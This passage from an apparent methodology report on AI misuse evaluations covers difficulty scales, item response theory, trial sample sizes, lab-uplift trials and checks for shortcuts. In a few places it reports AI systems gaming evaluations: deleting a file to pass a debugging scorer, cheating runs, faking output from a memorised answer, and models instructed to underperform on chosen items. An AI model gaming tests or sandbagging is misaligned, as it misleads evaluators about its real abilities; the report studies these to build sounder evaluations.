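An evaluator needs a way to measure difficulty before claiming that a benchmark item is about as hard as a step in a real attack. Evaluators use several scales, each based on the performance of a different group of people.

| Scale | Example | Whose performance it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a defined group | 18% completed molecular cloning | Novices with internet access |
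| Percentile among experts | A model outperformed 94% of expert virologists | Specialists in their own field |
| Human time | A task takes 110 minutes | Skilled people who know the field |
| First solve time | A team solved the task in 11 minutes | The fastest team in a competition |
| Expert rating | A task is "university level" | Whoever the raters have in mind |

Evaluators cannot convert one scale into another without data. A task that the fastest professional team solves in 11 minutes might take a competent programmer a day, and a novice might never solve it.

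### Success rates and percentiles

The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of a defined group that completes the task. In the Active Site trial, far fewer novices without AI succeeded at cloning than at cell culture, so cloning was harder for those people in that laboratory. This measure is the closest to a threat model because researchers can recruit people who resemble the actor in the model.

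A success rate also depends on how much time people have and who attempts the task, as with virus production in the same trial. Rates from small groups are imprecise. The 18% rate for cloning means that 14 of 76 people succeeded, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 29%.

Measuring every item this way is expensive, so evaluators often use a label for the group instead. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI both sorted security competitions into high-school, university and professional level. Such a label shows whom a competition was meant for, but not how many of those people could solve a given task.

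A percentile compares a test-taker with a group of experts. It describes a score on a whole test, not the difficulty of one item, but it helps readers who don't know whether 40% on a virology test is a good score. It depends heavily on which experts took part. If a model beats 28 out of 30 experts, its percentile is 93, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78 to 99. A model slightly better than the best expert also gets the same percentile as one that is far better.

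The larger problem for misuse evaluations is that experts may be the wrong comparison. A model that ranks below 90% of virologists could still know much more than a novice and might supply the knowledge the novice lacks. A low percentile among experts is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Time a skilled person needs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person with relevant expertise. A model's 50% time horizon is how long such a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes, though o3 could still fail at shorter tasks.

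As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers time people on the tasks and run each model about eight times on each one. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from eight to sixteen. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

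Human time is a common unit for very different tasks, which makes it useful for tracking progress. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

But a long task is not always difficult. In the Los Alamos pilot, participants left bacteria to grow overnight, which took many hours but required no skill. A quick task can also be difficult, since an expert might spot a flaw in a program within minutes that a beginner would never notice. The times also come from people who already know the field, so the same task could take weeks if the actor in the threat model doesn't.

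The scale also has an upper limit, which the strongest models have reached. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, probably because few of them are long enough to show where such models start to fail, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve beyond most of the data. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

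Adding longer tasks extends the scale, but evaluators then have to check that old and new results are comparable. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of 33 models. The new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, suggesting the scale was fairly stable for those models. METR could not retest some of the others because they were no longer publicly available. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new results, also omits some releases.

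### First solve time

Security competitions provide timings that evaluators can obtain with almost no effort. First solve time is how long the first human team took to solve a problem. In Cybench, whose tasks come from four professional-level competitions, first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

In 2024, first solve time predicted models' results well. Zhang and colleagues found that at least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved a harder one without hints. The cutoff has since risen and become less sharp. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, succeeded about 99% of the time on tasks under 21 minutes, 50% of the time on those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the time on longer ones.

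Gekker and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for other sets of tasks. Some cryptography problems, including three they cite from the CSAW competition, require brute force, where a computer tries huge numbers of possible keys. A team may see the solution immediately but be unable to submit it until the program finishes. First solve time would make these problems look hard even though the team spent most of that time waiting. Murray and colleagues add that some tasks take a long time because they are tedious.

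First solve time also depends on how many teams compete. Suppose each team independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem within an hour. The chance that at least one team does so is 41% with five teams and over 99% with 50, so the same problem would look easier in the larger competition. GPT-4o solved a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes when given a series of guiding questions, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this time is hard to compare with those of the other tasks it solved, because the task came from a different competition. The human teams also didn't have the guiding questions, so their time overstates the difficulty of the guided version.

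Murray and colleagues point out that even within one benchmark, a model that can solve a 40-minute task will not necessarily solve every shorter one. They still had to pick a single task to represent each model's ability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they chose from ten reference tasks. If they counted only the group of tasks that the model solved reliably, they got an 11-minute task, but if they also included half of the middle group, they got a 43-minute task. An evaluator who reports a model's level as a first solve time should therefore also report the success rate behind it.

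### Expert ratings

If nobody has timed or tested people on a task, evaluators can ask experts how hard it is. This is often the only option for hazardous tasks, but experts can misjudge what other people will struggle with, as they did with cell culture before the Active Site trial.

Ratings from different sources are also hard to compare. The organisers of the CSAW competition assign points to each problem before anyone attempts it. Zhang and colleagues judged a problem with the highest difficulty rating in a dataset built from that competition to be comparable to a Cybench task that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. Cybench's hardest task took over 30 times as long.

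Asking experts to rank tasks avoids the need for a shared idea of what "hard" means. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, and the reward for finding each vulnerability turned out to be a poor guide to it. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, such as by estimating how long each would take a person. They combined the rankings into one and had a cybersecurity expert check part of it.

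The combined ranking of 47 tasks, from easiest to hardest, did not match what models could do. In the benchmark's published results, OpenAI's o3, working through a coding tool, found five of the vulnerabilities, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To give the model a single capability level, the researchers added up these positions, which gave 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions added up to no more than 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had found only two of those, and the other three vulnerabilities it found were much harder than the 14th task by this ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

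### Item response theory

None of these scales fully separates the difficulty of a task from the ability of the people who tried it. If 20% of one group solve task A and 60% of another group solve task B, task B may be easier or the second group may be more capable. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, estimates both difficulty and ability from the pattern of who solved which tasks.

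In the simplest version, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use for AI benchmarks, each test-taker has an ability *θ* and each item has a difficulty *b*. The probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It is 88% if ability is two units higher than difficulty, and 12% if ability is two units lower. The units have no meaning outside the data, so converting a difficulty of 2 into minutes or years of training requires further evidence.

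A common extension adds a discrimination *a* for each item, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use this version. It also gives a formula for an item's information, which measures how much one answer helps to pin down a test-taker's ability:

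*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

With a discrimination of 1, an item that a model passes half the time has an information value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An item that it passes either 5% or 95% of the time has a value of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the first item is about 5.3 times as informative.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items that the model passes half the time, the standard error is 0.20. With 100 items that it passes 5% of the time, the standard error is 0.46, and the evaluator would need about 526 such items to reduce it to 0.20.

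The comparison holds only if the items have equal discrimination. A badly written item that a model passes half the time might have a discrimination of 0.4 and an information value of 0.04, which is less than the hard item's. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also notes that higher discrimination helps mainly when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. If the two are equal, doubling the discrimination from 1 to 2 raises the information from 0.25 to 1. For the item with a 5% success rate, the same doubling at the same difficulty would cut the success rate to about 0.3% and the information to 0.011.

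Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They chose each item based on the model's previous answers and could estimate the full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, which reduced the cost by 97 to 99%. The benchmarks tested whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. None measured dangerous capabilities. In benchmarks that do, each item may be a long task, and far fewer models may have results.

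The estimates are unstable when they are based on few results. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 items that seemed to discriminate best on one benchmark in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Statistical constraints that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. Discrimination also varied about tenfold within every benchmark, which is evidence against the simpler formula that Sun and colleagues use, at least for safety benchmarks.

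A more serious limit for misuse evaluation is that the method cannot place an item on the difficulty scale if every model fails it. The data show only that the item is harder than the models can manage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that all the models had passed or all had failed, which makes sense when the aim is to compare current models. But a misuse benchmark needs items that every model fails for early warning, and their difficulty has to be estimated from tests with people or from expert judgement.

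Estimated ability also differs from a score. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination. A safety policy whose threshold is a percentage of correct answers would therefore need a new threshold if it switched to ability estimates.

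### Why people and models find different tasks hard

Item response theory can use answers from people, models or both. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses answers from language models, so its estimates describe what is difficult for models. *AUDITA* (2026), which uses questions about audio recordings, compares answers from models and groups of people to look for gaps between human and machine ability.

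Combining results from people and models is risky if different items are hard for each group, because the formula gives each item only one difficulty. Suppose 5% of novices and 95% of models can recall an obscure fact, while 70% of novices and 30% of models can read a blurred photograph of a gel. With equal numbers of novices and models, both items would have an overall success rate of 50% and so look equally difficult. Estimating difficulty separately for each group would show the difference.

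One reason for such differences is that a model may have seen a published solution in training, which makes the task much easier for it than for a person who hasn't seen one. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on problems from the 2022 CSAW final but scored no points on those from 2023, which appeared after its training data ended. The 2023 problems may, however, have been harder for everyone.

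Models are also vulnerable to distractions that might not trouble an expert. Gekker and colleagues suggest that naming variables after unrelated encryption standards can greatly reduce a model's performance on a test of finding cryptographic weaknesses. Such names make the item harder for the model without making the weakness itself harder to find.

In other cases, a model finds an easier route than the one the evaluator intended. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task that scored an AI system on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file and produced an empty output, which earned it a nearly perfect score. When a model takes this shortcut, the time a person would need to fix the bug doesn't measure how hard the task was for the model. An item is only as hard as the easiest way to pass it, so Gekker and colleagues recommend working out every kind of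 output that would pass.

A model's failure can be a misleading measure of difficulty too. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience with Terminal Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, criticises task writers who start with a solvable task and remove words from the instructions until models fail. A model may also fail because it wrote a dollar sign where the scoring program expected a plain number. Bercovich wants the difficulty to come from the problem itself and the instructions to be unambiguous.

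This advice needs some adjustment for misuse evaluations, because a helpful model has to cope with a novice's vague questions. An evaluator can keep the ambiguity in real users' questions while removing ambiguity about what counts as a correct answer.

Unusual patterns of success can show where a difficulty scale does not fit a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a set of answers is for a test-taker of a given ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. In their tests, this method caught at least 80% of the cases in which they had told models to behave differently on selected items, and it also flagged about 10% of ordinary models. However, if the scale comes from human performance, an honest model could produce the same pattern, because the items that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people.

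### Tying the scale to the actor

A misuse evaluation needs two measures of difficulty for each step. How hard the step is without AI for the actor in the threat model determines whether it is a barrier, and how hard it is for the AI model determines whether the model could remove that barrier. A step that stops novices and is easy for AI models is a concern even if experts find it trivial, but help with that step adds little risk if the actor is an expert.

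The scale should be most precise near the capability threshold. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, the threshold lies between a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice. Suppose tests with people show that non-experts have an ability of −1 and apprentices an ability of 1, and that every item has a discrimination of 1. On an item with a difficulty of 1, 12% of non-experts and 50% of apprentices would succeed. On an item with a difficulty of 4, the rates would be about 1% and 5%. The easier item therefore separates the two groups much better.

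Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that many had large gaps in the range of difficulty they covered. If a model improves only on tasks whose difficulty falls inside a gap, its score may not change, and running the same items again will not help. Sun and colleagues suggest spreading items evenly over the range when nothing is known about which difficulties matter. A threat model shows which difficulties matter, so a misuse benchmark should have more items around the threshold.

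To place the actor on the scale, researchers need to test people who resemble the actor, but each person doesn't have to attempt every item. If different people attempt overlapping sets of items, researchers can use item response theory to estimate everyone's ability on a common scale. If 120 people each attempted 10 of 60 items, every item would get 20 attempts. For an item with a 50% success rate, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a serious barrier from a trivial step, but not to rank items of similar difficulty. Researchers would still need proxy tasks and expert ratings for the most dangerous steps.

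## How can an evaluator show that a task is neither too easy nor too hard?

If a task is too easy, a model can pass it without giving anyone an ability they lacked, and the evaluator raises a false alarm. If it is too hard, a model can fail it and still give an attacker all the help that the real step requires. Gekker and colleagues consider both errors harmful, because missing a dangerous capability leaves a serious risk in place, and needless restrictions may make people distrust the evaluation when a real risk appears.

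The evaluator has to show that a task is not too easy for the actor in the threat model and not too hard for people who already have the skills that the actor lacks.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Not too easy | Most people who resemble the actor fail without AI |
| Not too easy | The answer is neither in the model's training data nor one search away |
| Not too easy | No shortcut satisfies the scoring rule |
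| Not too hard | Qualified people complete the task with the stated resources |
| Not too hard | Every obstacle also exists in the threat model |
| Not too hard | The scoring records partial progress |

A low success rate among novices, such as 5%, shows that a task is not too easy for them. It doesn't show that the task isn't too hard, because a broken scoring program could produce the same result.

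### Misjudged difficulty in the Active Site trial

Well-informed people badly misjudged the difficulty of the Active Site trial, which tested novices on laboratory tasks with and without AI. To decide how many participants they needed, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the same two completion rates.

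| Prediction or result | Without AI | With AI | Implied uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions of how many novices would succeed, even though they knew the work best. They may have known how hard the tasks are for a trained person but underestimated how much a novice has to find out first. With only 17 virologists, their difference from the other forecasters was not statistically significant, so this result is weak evidence against asking specialists and a better reason to test novices.

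Misjudging a task's difficulty is a separate error from misjudging how much AI helps. The virologists' two medians imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated by combining results from all the tasks. The superforecasters judged difficulty much more accurately, but their forecasts implied a ratio of 2.

The planners' assumptions for each task show where they went wrong.

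| Task | Assumed without AI | Observed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

Hong and colleagues write that cell culture was much easier than anticipated. It was easier than experts generally expected, but the 53% success rate the team had used for planning was almost exactly right. Their largest error was in molecular cloning, where they had assumed a 58.5% success rate and observed 18%. Correcting that figure alone in their calculation gives about a 6% chance of completing all three tasks, close to the actual result. The close match is partly luck, because virus production was also harder than they had assumed, but the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, which raised the share who completed all three.

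The models' mistakes help explain why the AI group did so much worse at cloning than planned. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models often gave wrong advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, whereas a 2026 model recommended the correct ones.

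Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, but even a small one could have caught an error of this size. At a true success rate of 18%, a pilot of ten novices would have had about a 91% chance of three or fewer successes, compared with only 7% if the assumed rate of 58.5% had been correct. The pilot would have needed novices like those in the trial and a similar amount of time, so it would have been expensive, but it would have cost far less than a full trial with too few participants.

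The researchers also had to change some pass marks. On the second day, so few participants had passed the pipetting warm-up that they were allowed to move on with errors of up to 10% instead of 5%. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They set the new target to match what their own staff could achieve. They could have found the problem before the trial by having a staff member try the task with the participants' materials.

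### What the wrong difficulty costs

If a task is too hard, a trial needs many more people to detect the same uplift ratio. Let *C* be the success rate without AI and *T* the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*C*(1 − *C*) + *T*(1 − *T*)] / (*T* − *C*)²

Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 317 people per group if 6.6% succeed without AI, but only about 40 if 30% do. The next table gives the group sizes needed for other success rates, rounded to the nearest ten.

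| Success without AI | Highest possible uplift ratio | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1,140 | 100 |
| 6.6% | 15.2 | 320 | 160 |
| 18.8% | 5.3 | 90 | 280 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 40 | 350 |
| 80% | 1.25 | Impossible | 200 |

A low success rate without AI makes a doubling harder to detect but a ten-percentage-point rise easier. Whether a task is too hard for a trial therefore depends on the effect the evaluator is looking for. The Active Site trial would almost certainly have detected a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 40%. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5%.

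Repeating the trial with the same main outcome might not help much. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 6.6% still succeeded without AI, detecting a rise to 11% would take about 650 people per group, so a trial the size of the first would probably miss it.

At the other extreme, if 80% of the control group succeed, the uplift ratio cannot exceed 1.25. In the pipetting warm-up, 78% succeeded without AI and 82% with it. Confirming a difference that small would take roughly 1,500 people per group. Improvement is also hard to see in the uplift ratio when most people already succeed. An AI model that halved the failure rate from 20% to 10% would have a ratio of only 1.13.

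### Resolution and representativeness

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends choosing tasks that are safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. A task is resolving if very few or no people in the control group can complete it. It is representative if someone in a reasonable threat model would use the same procedure with similar equipment. For example, a lone beginner would not have costly software, so a task that requires it does not represent that threat.

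The case for high resolution is strongest when a trial is very small and AI makes a large difference. With five people in each group, no successes without AI and four with it give a one-sided P value of 0.02. Two successes without AI and five with it give 0.08, even though everyone with AI succeeded. But if hardly anyone in either group succeeds, the trial provides almost no evidence about AI's effect. A better requirement is that most people fail without AI and that a person who gets good advice can succeed.

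Resolution and representativeness can conflict because the threat model determines what the attacker has to do, and that may not be very hard. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people without AI eventually completed the task. The researchers think finding a procedure with both properties would take immense effort, with volunteers trying one candidate after another. They recommend choosing a representative procedure and making it harder by limiting time, withholding reagents or mislabelling samples.

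An evaluator could first try two simpler changes, withholding the researchers' help and counting only as many attempts as the attacker could make. These would raise the difficulty without adding anything artificial. Only one of the five succeeded at the first attempt, so allowing a second made the task look much easier.

The step itself may also be easy. If people like the attacker can do it without AI, it is not a barrier, and making the task harder would hide that. Another part of the workflow may then be a better source of test items.

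### Do artificial obstacles measure something else?

Evaluators disagree about whether to add obstacles such as limits on time and attempts. Gekker and colleagues regard these limits as a way to adjust difficulty without changing what a task tests, or to imitate the constraints on real attackers. Bercovich objects that a task is not hard for a good reason if the difficulty comes from halving the time allowed. For a misuse evaluation, an obstacle is easiest to defend if the actor in the threat model would face it too.

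Time limits can turn a difference in speed into a difference in success. In the Active Site trial, half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45. If the trial had ended on day 40, most of the AI group would have succeeded and most of the control group would have failed. That would be the right comparison for an attacker with 40 days, but it would exaggerate the uplift for one with more time. The evaluator should take the limit from the threat model and record when each person succeeds, so that others can apply a different limit.

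Leaving reagents out of a task is reasonable if the attacker would have trouble obtaining them. The Los Alamos researchers give the example of a lone, low-skilled person working with limited and unsuitable supplies. A task that removes supplies to match that person's situation tests whether AI helps people manage without them. The evaluator still has to check that an expert can complete the task with the remaining supplies.

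Mislabelled samples are harder to justify. Beginners may mix up their own tubes, but a researcher who secretly swaps the labels is testing whether people can detect sabotage. Letting participants label their own samples and recording any mix-ups would be more realistic.

The researchers want the added obstacles to be hard to diagnose without AI, which also creates a bias. If evaluators choose an obstacle because they expect AI to solve it, they build some of the uplift into the test. They could avoid this by choosing obstacles from records of what goes wrong in real laboratories, without first checking which ones AI can solve.

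Researchers can test whether an obstacle distorts the result by adding it for a randomly chosen half of each group, with and without AI. If AI raises success by ten percentage points both with and without the obstacle, the obstacle has no effect on the measured uplift. If AI adds 30 points with the obstacle and ten without it, much of the measured uplift depends on the obstacle. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one overall effect of the same size, so few trials could do this. The test is much easier in an automated benchmark, where a model can attempt both versions of the task many times.

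### Misleading cues

A model that fails because of distractions, such as the misleading variable names that Gekker and colleagues suggest, may still be dangerous. A user could tell it to rename the variables or ignore their names, and the program an attacker targets may have ordinary names. An evaluator should run the task with and without the misleading names. If the model passes only without them, its failure with them is evidence of safety only if real targets contain similar distractions.

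The work normally involves some confusing information. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records a laboratory had when it chose its next experiment, without pointing out which ones mattered.

The 20 tasks come from real work in drug discovery and genomics, and the best agents met about 41% of the scoring criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists routinely face. Evaluators can defend this kind of difficulty because it is already part of scientists' work.

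### Removing internet access

Some evaluators disconnect models from the internet for safety, or to stop them from looking up the answer. Gekker and colleagues illustrate the resulting dilemma with a test in which a model has to find a software vulnerability. The model may remember the vulnerability from its training data or, if it wasn't there, find a description of it online. Disconnecting the model prevents only the online search, and it makes the test less realistic because real attackers normally have internet access.

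An offline test is more informative when the model passes than when it fails. A model that passes offline could probably also pass with internet access, provided it didn't remember the answer. But failing offline is weak evidence about what an attacker who is online could do, because the model might have passed after reading a manual. To argue that a model is safe, an evaluator therefore needs a test with internet access or a realistic substitute, such as a stored collection of the web pages that an attacker would probably use. Evaluators have less need to cut off internet access if the problem is newly written and has no published answer.

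### Remembered answers and shortcuts

Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had apparently memorised a challenge from a security competition. The task was to extract hidden text from a file. The model never opened the file. It wrote a command along with the output it expected, which included the correct text. It passed, but the result gave no evidence that it could solve a new challenge.

An evaluator can remove information that a solver needs and check whether the model still gets the right answer. The evaluator can also change details such as names, numbers or the location of a fault each time the task runs. Gekker and colleagues caution that models may recognize the task despite these changes, so evaluators should measure how much the changes affect performance.

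A result can still be relevant to misuse when the model has memorised the answer, because repeating a dangerous fact helps an attacker who could not find it. Memorisation is a problem when the task is a harmless proxy, because remembering the proxy's answer does not show that the model could answer the dangerous question it stands for.

Bercovich recommends looking for shortcuts by asking whether anyone could pass without doing the task. He has helped compile a collection of 331 task environments that agents could exploit this way, with records of 3,632 exploits. After closing a shortcut, evaluators should run the intended solution again, because the fix may have made the task impossible.

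A scoring program can also reject correct work, especially if its developer wrote it around a single solution. Bercovich suggests temporarily telling an agent which method to use. If the agent then passes, the hard part was choosing the method. If it still fails, the scoring program may be rejecting correct work.

### Showing that qualified people can do it

A developer's own solution is not enough to show that a task is possible, because the developer already knows the answer. Bercovich wants the solution to start from the same information the agent receives and include every step needed to reach the answer. If the task is to diagnose a fault, the solution should include the investigation that identifies the cause. In the Los Alamos pilot, a technician completed the procedure with the supplied materials before any volunteers attempted it.

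Testing qualified people on the tasks is especially important if developers select tasks that models fail. Without human checks, this selection would increase the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 draft tasks are impossible because of a mistake, and a model passes 70% of the 90 sound ones. If developers discard every task the model passes, 37 tasks remain and 10 of them are faulty, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 27%. If the model passed 95% of the sound tasks instead, about 70% of the remaining tasks would be faulty. Reilly and colleagues rework tasks that an AI solver passes trivially, then have biologists verify every task.

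Evaluators should also check whether a model fails for the reason they expected. If a task is meant to test whether a model can interpret an experiment, but every failed attempt ends with a formatting error, the failures don't show that the interpretation is difficult.

Adding a hint can help identify what makes a task difficult. Bercovich considers a task weak if adding one fact makes it very easy, because the task was only testing whether the agent knew that fact. Reilly and colleagues use one-sentence hints to show that agents have knowledge they fail to use when choosing an experiment.

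A misuse evaluation task that omits a fact is too hard if a real attacker would already know that fact and include it in the question. If the attacker does not know the fact and cannot find it, lacking it may be what stops the attack, in which case the task tests a critical capability.

Partial scores reduce the risk of mistaking a near miss for a lack of ability. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly simulates 90% of a process but scores zero because of a mistake at the end. An attacker might be able to correct that mistake. Bercovich suggests building a new task around the hard parts that a model misses. For a misuse benchmark, this makes sense only if those parts would also stop an attacker.

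Evaluators who use partial scores still need enough participants. Active Site argues that differences were easier to detect on individual tasks because their success rates were closer to 50%. Cell culture was the only core task near that level, and reliably detecting its observed difference, 55% against 69%, would still take about 200 people per group.

### A worked justification

This example uses a harmless task and invented results. The attacker in the threat model works alone and has no laboratory experience, but has internet access and plenty of time. The evaluator suspects that such a person would get stuck when an experiment went wrong, so the task is to find a mistake in a series of food dye dilutions.

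A novice has prepared twelve tubes of dye, each meant to be half as strong as the one before, and measured how much light each absorbs. From tube 7 on, the novice misread the scale on a second pipette and transferred too little each time, so the readings fall too quickly. The first two readings are identical because the dye is too dark for the instrument, and a beginner might blame tube 2. This misleading cue is acceptable because it comes from the equipment.

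The model receives the readings, the novice's notes, and photographs of both pipettes. To pass, it must name the first faulty tube, identify the incorrect setting, and give the correct one. The evaluator records each part separately. People can answer the same questions on a computer, so their results apply to the version the model attempts.

Ten laboratory technicians try the task first, and nine pass. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 60% to 98%, which is enough to show that qualified people can usually do the task. The tenth technician could not read one of the photographs. The evaluator replaces it, because a real user could take another photograph.

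The evaluator then checks whether the model can pass by a shortcut. Advice to start again and check the pipettes fails, because the novice could misread the scale again. Listing several possible tubes also fails. But when the evaluator blanks out the photographs, the model still passes 6 of 20 runs, because the file names include the pipette settings. The evaluator renames the files, checks that a technician can still solve the task, and runs the model another 20 times with blank photographs. The model fails every run. Its true pass rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the evaluator also changes the faulty tube and the setting between runs.

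Novices attempt the task only after the earlier repairs, which could have changed its difficulty. They have a full day and can use the internet but not AI. Twelve of the 40 pass (30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%), which supports the claim that most novices fail under these conditions. Their search histories show that they found general guides to dilution but no page with the answer. If the evaluator later runs a trial, it should allow for a true pass rate near 18%. Detecting a doubling from that rate would require about 90 people per group, compared with 40 if the rate were 30%.

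The evaluator also prepares an easier and a harder version of the task, each differing from the original in one feature. Different people attempt each version, because anyone who has seen one version would have an advantage on another.

| Version | What changes | Novices who pass | Technicians who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | The notes give the expected reading for each tube | 11 of 20 (55%) | 5 of 5 |
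| Standard | Nothing | 12 of 40 (30%) | 9 of 10 |
| Harder | A second mistake, in tube 10, partly hides the first | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 10 |

If a model passes only the easier version, it can find the mistake once someone has worked out what the readings should be. If it passes the standard version, it can do something most of these novices cannot, even if it fails the harder version.

The evaluator should decide in advance when to retire the task. Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating how long a set of evaluations will stay useful, and an author writing for METR notes that models beat most benchmarks within months. In this example, the evaluator stops using the task to compare models once leading models pass the harder version in more than 90% of runs. The evaluator withdraws the task immediately if the answers become public, and stops treating the step as a barrier if more than half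 of a new group of novices pass without AI. Any replacement needs its own tests with novices and technicians. A model that fails the replacement still has the ability it showed on the original task.

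## How should human use of AI be built into an evaluation?

A person using a model has to decide what to ask, which model to ask, whether to believe the answer and when to stop. These decisions can make the person's result much better or worse than you would expect from the model's benchmark score. Evaluators can account for them by running full trials with human users or, more cheaply, by building parts of the user's behaviour into an automated test.

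### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* measured how much AI helped 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, all done on computers. Ten had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 could program in Python and did coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did only one task.

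Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a multi-step design exercise in virology. Participants with AI could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Participants without AI used ordinary web search and avoided its AI summaries.

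After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

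The benefit of AI varied between tasks. On one coding task from ABC-Bench, participants averaged 78% with AI and 17% without it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, they averaged 41% with AI and 10% without it. On the virology design exercise, they scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers gave both groups the scientific paper behind the exercise and suspect that this removed much of the work AI would have helped with, but they did not test this by withholding the paper. If they are right, giving participants a document that an attacker would have to find can hide uplift.

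Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four task sets that both groups answered. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. It shows that AI and extra time together can bring a novice to an expert's score, but not how much AI would help without the extra time.

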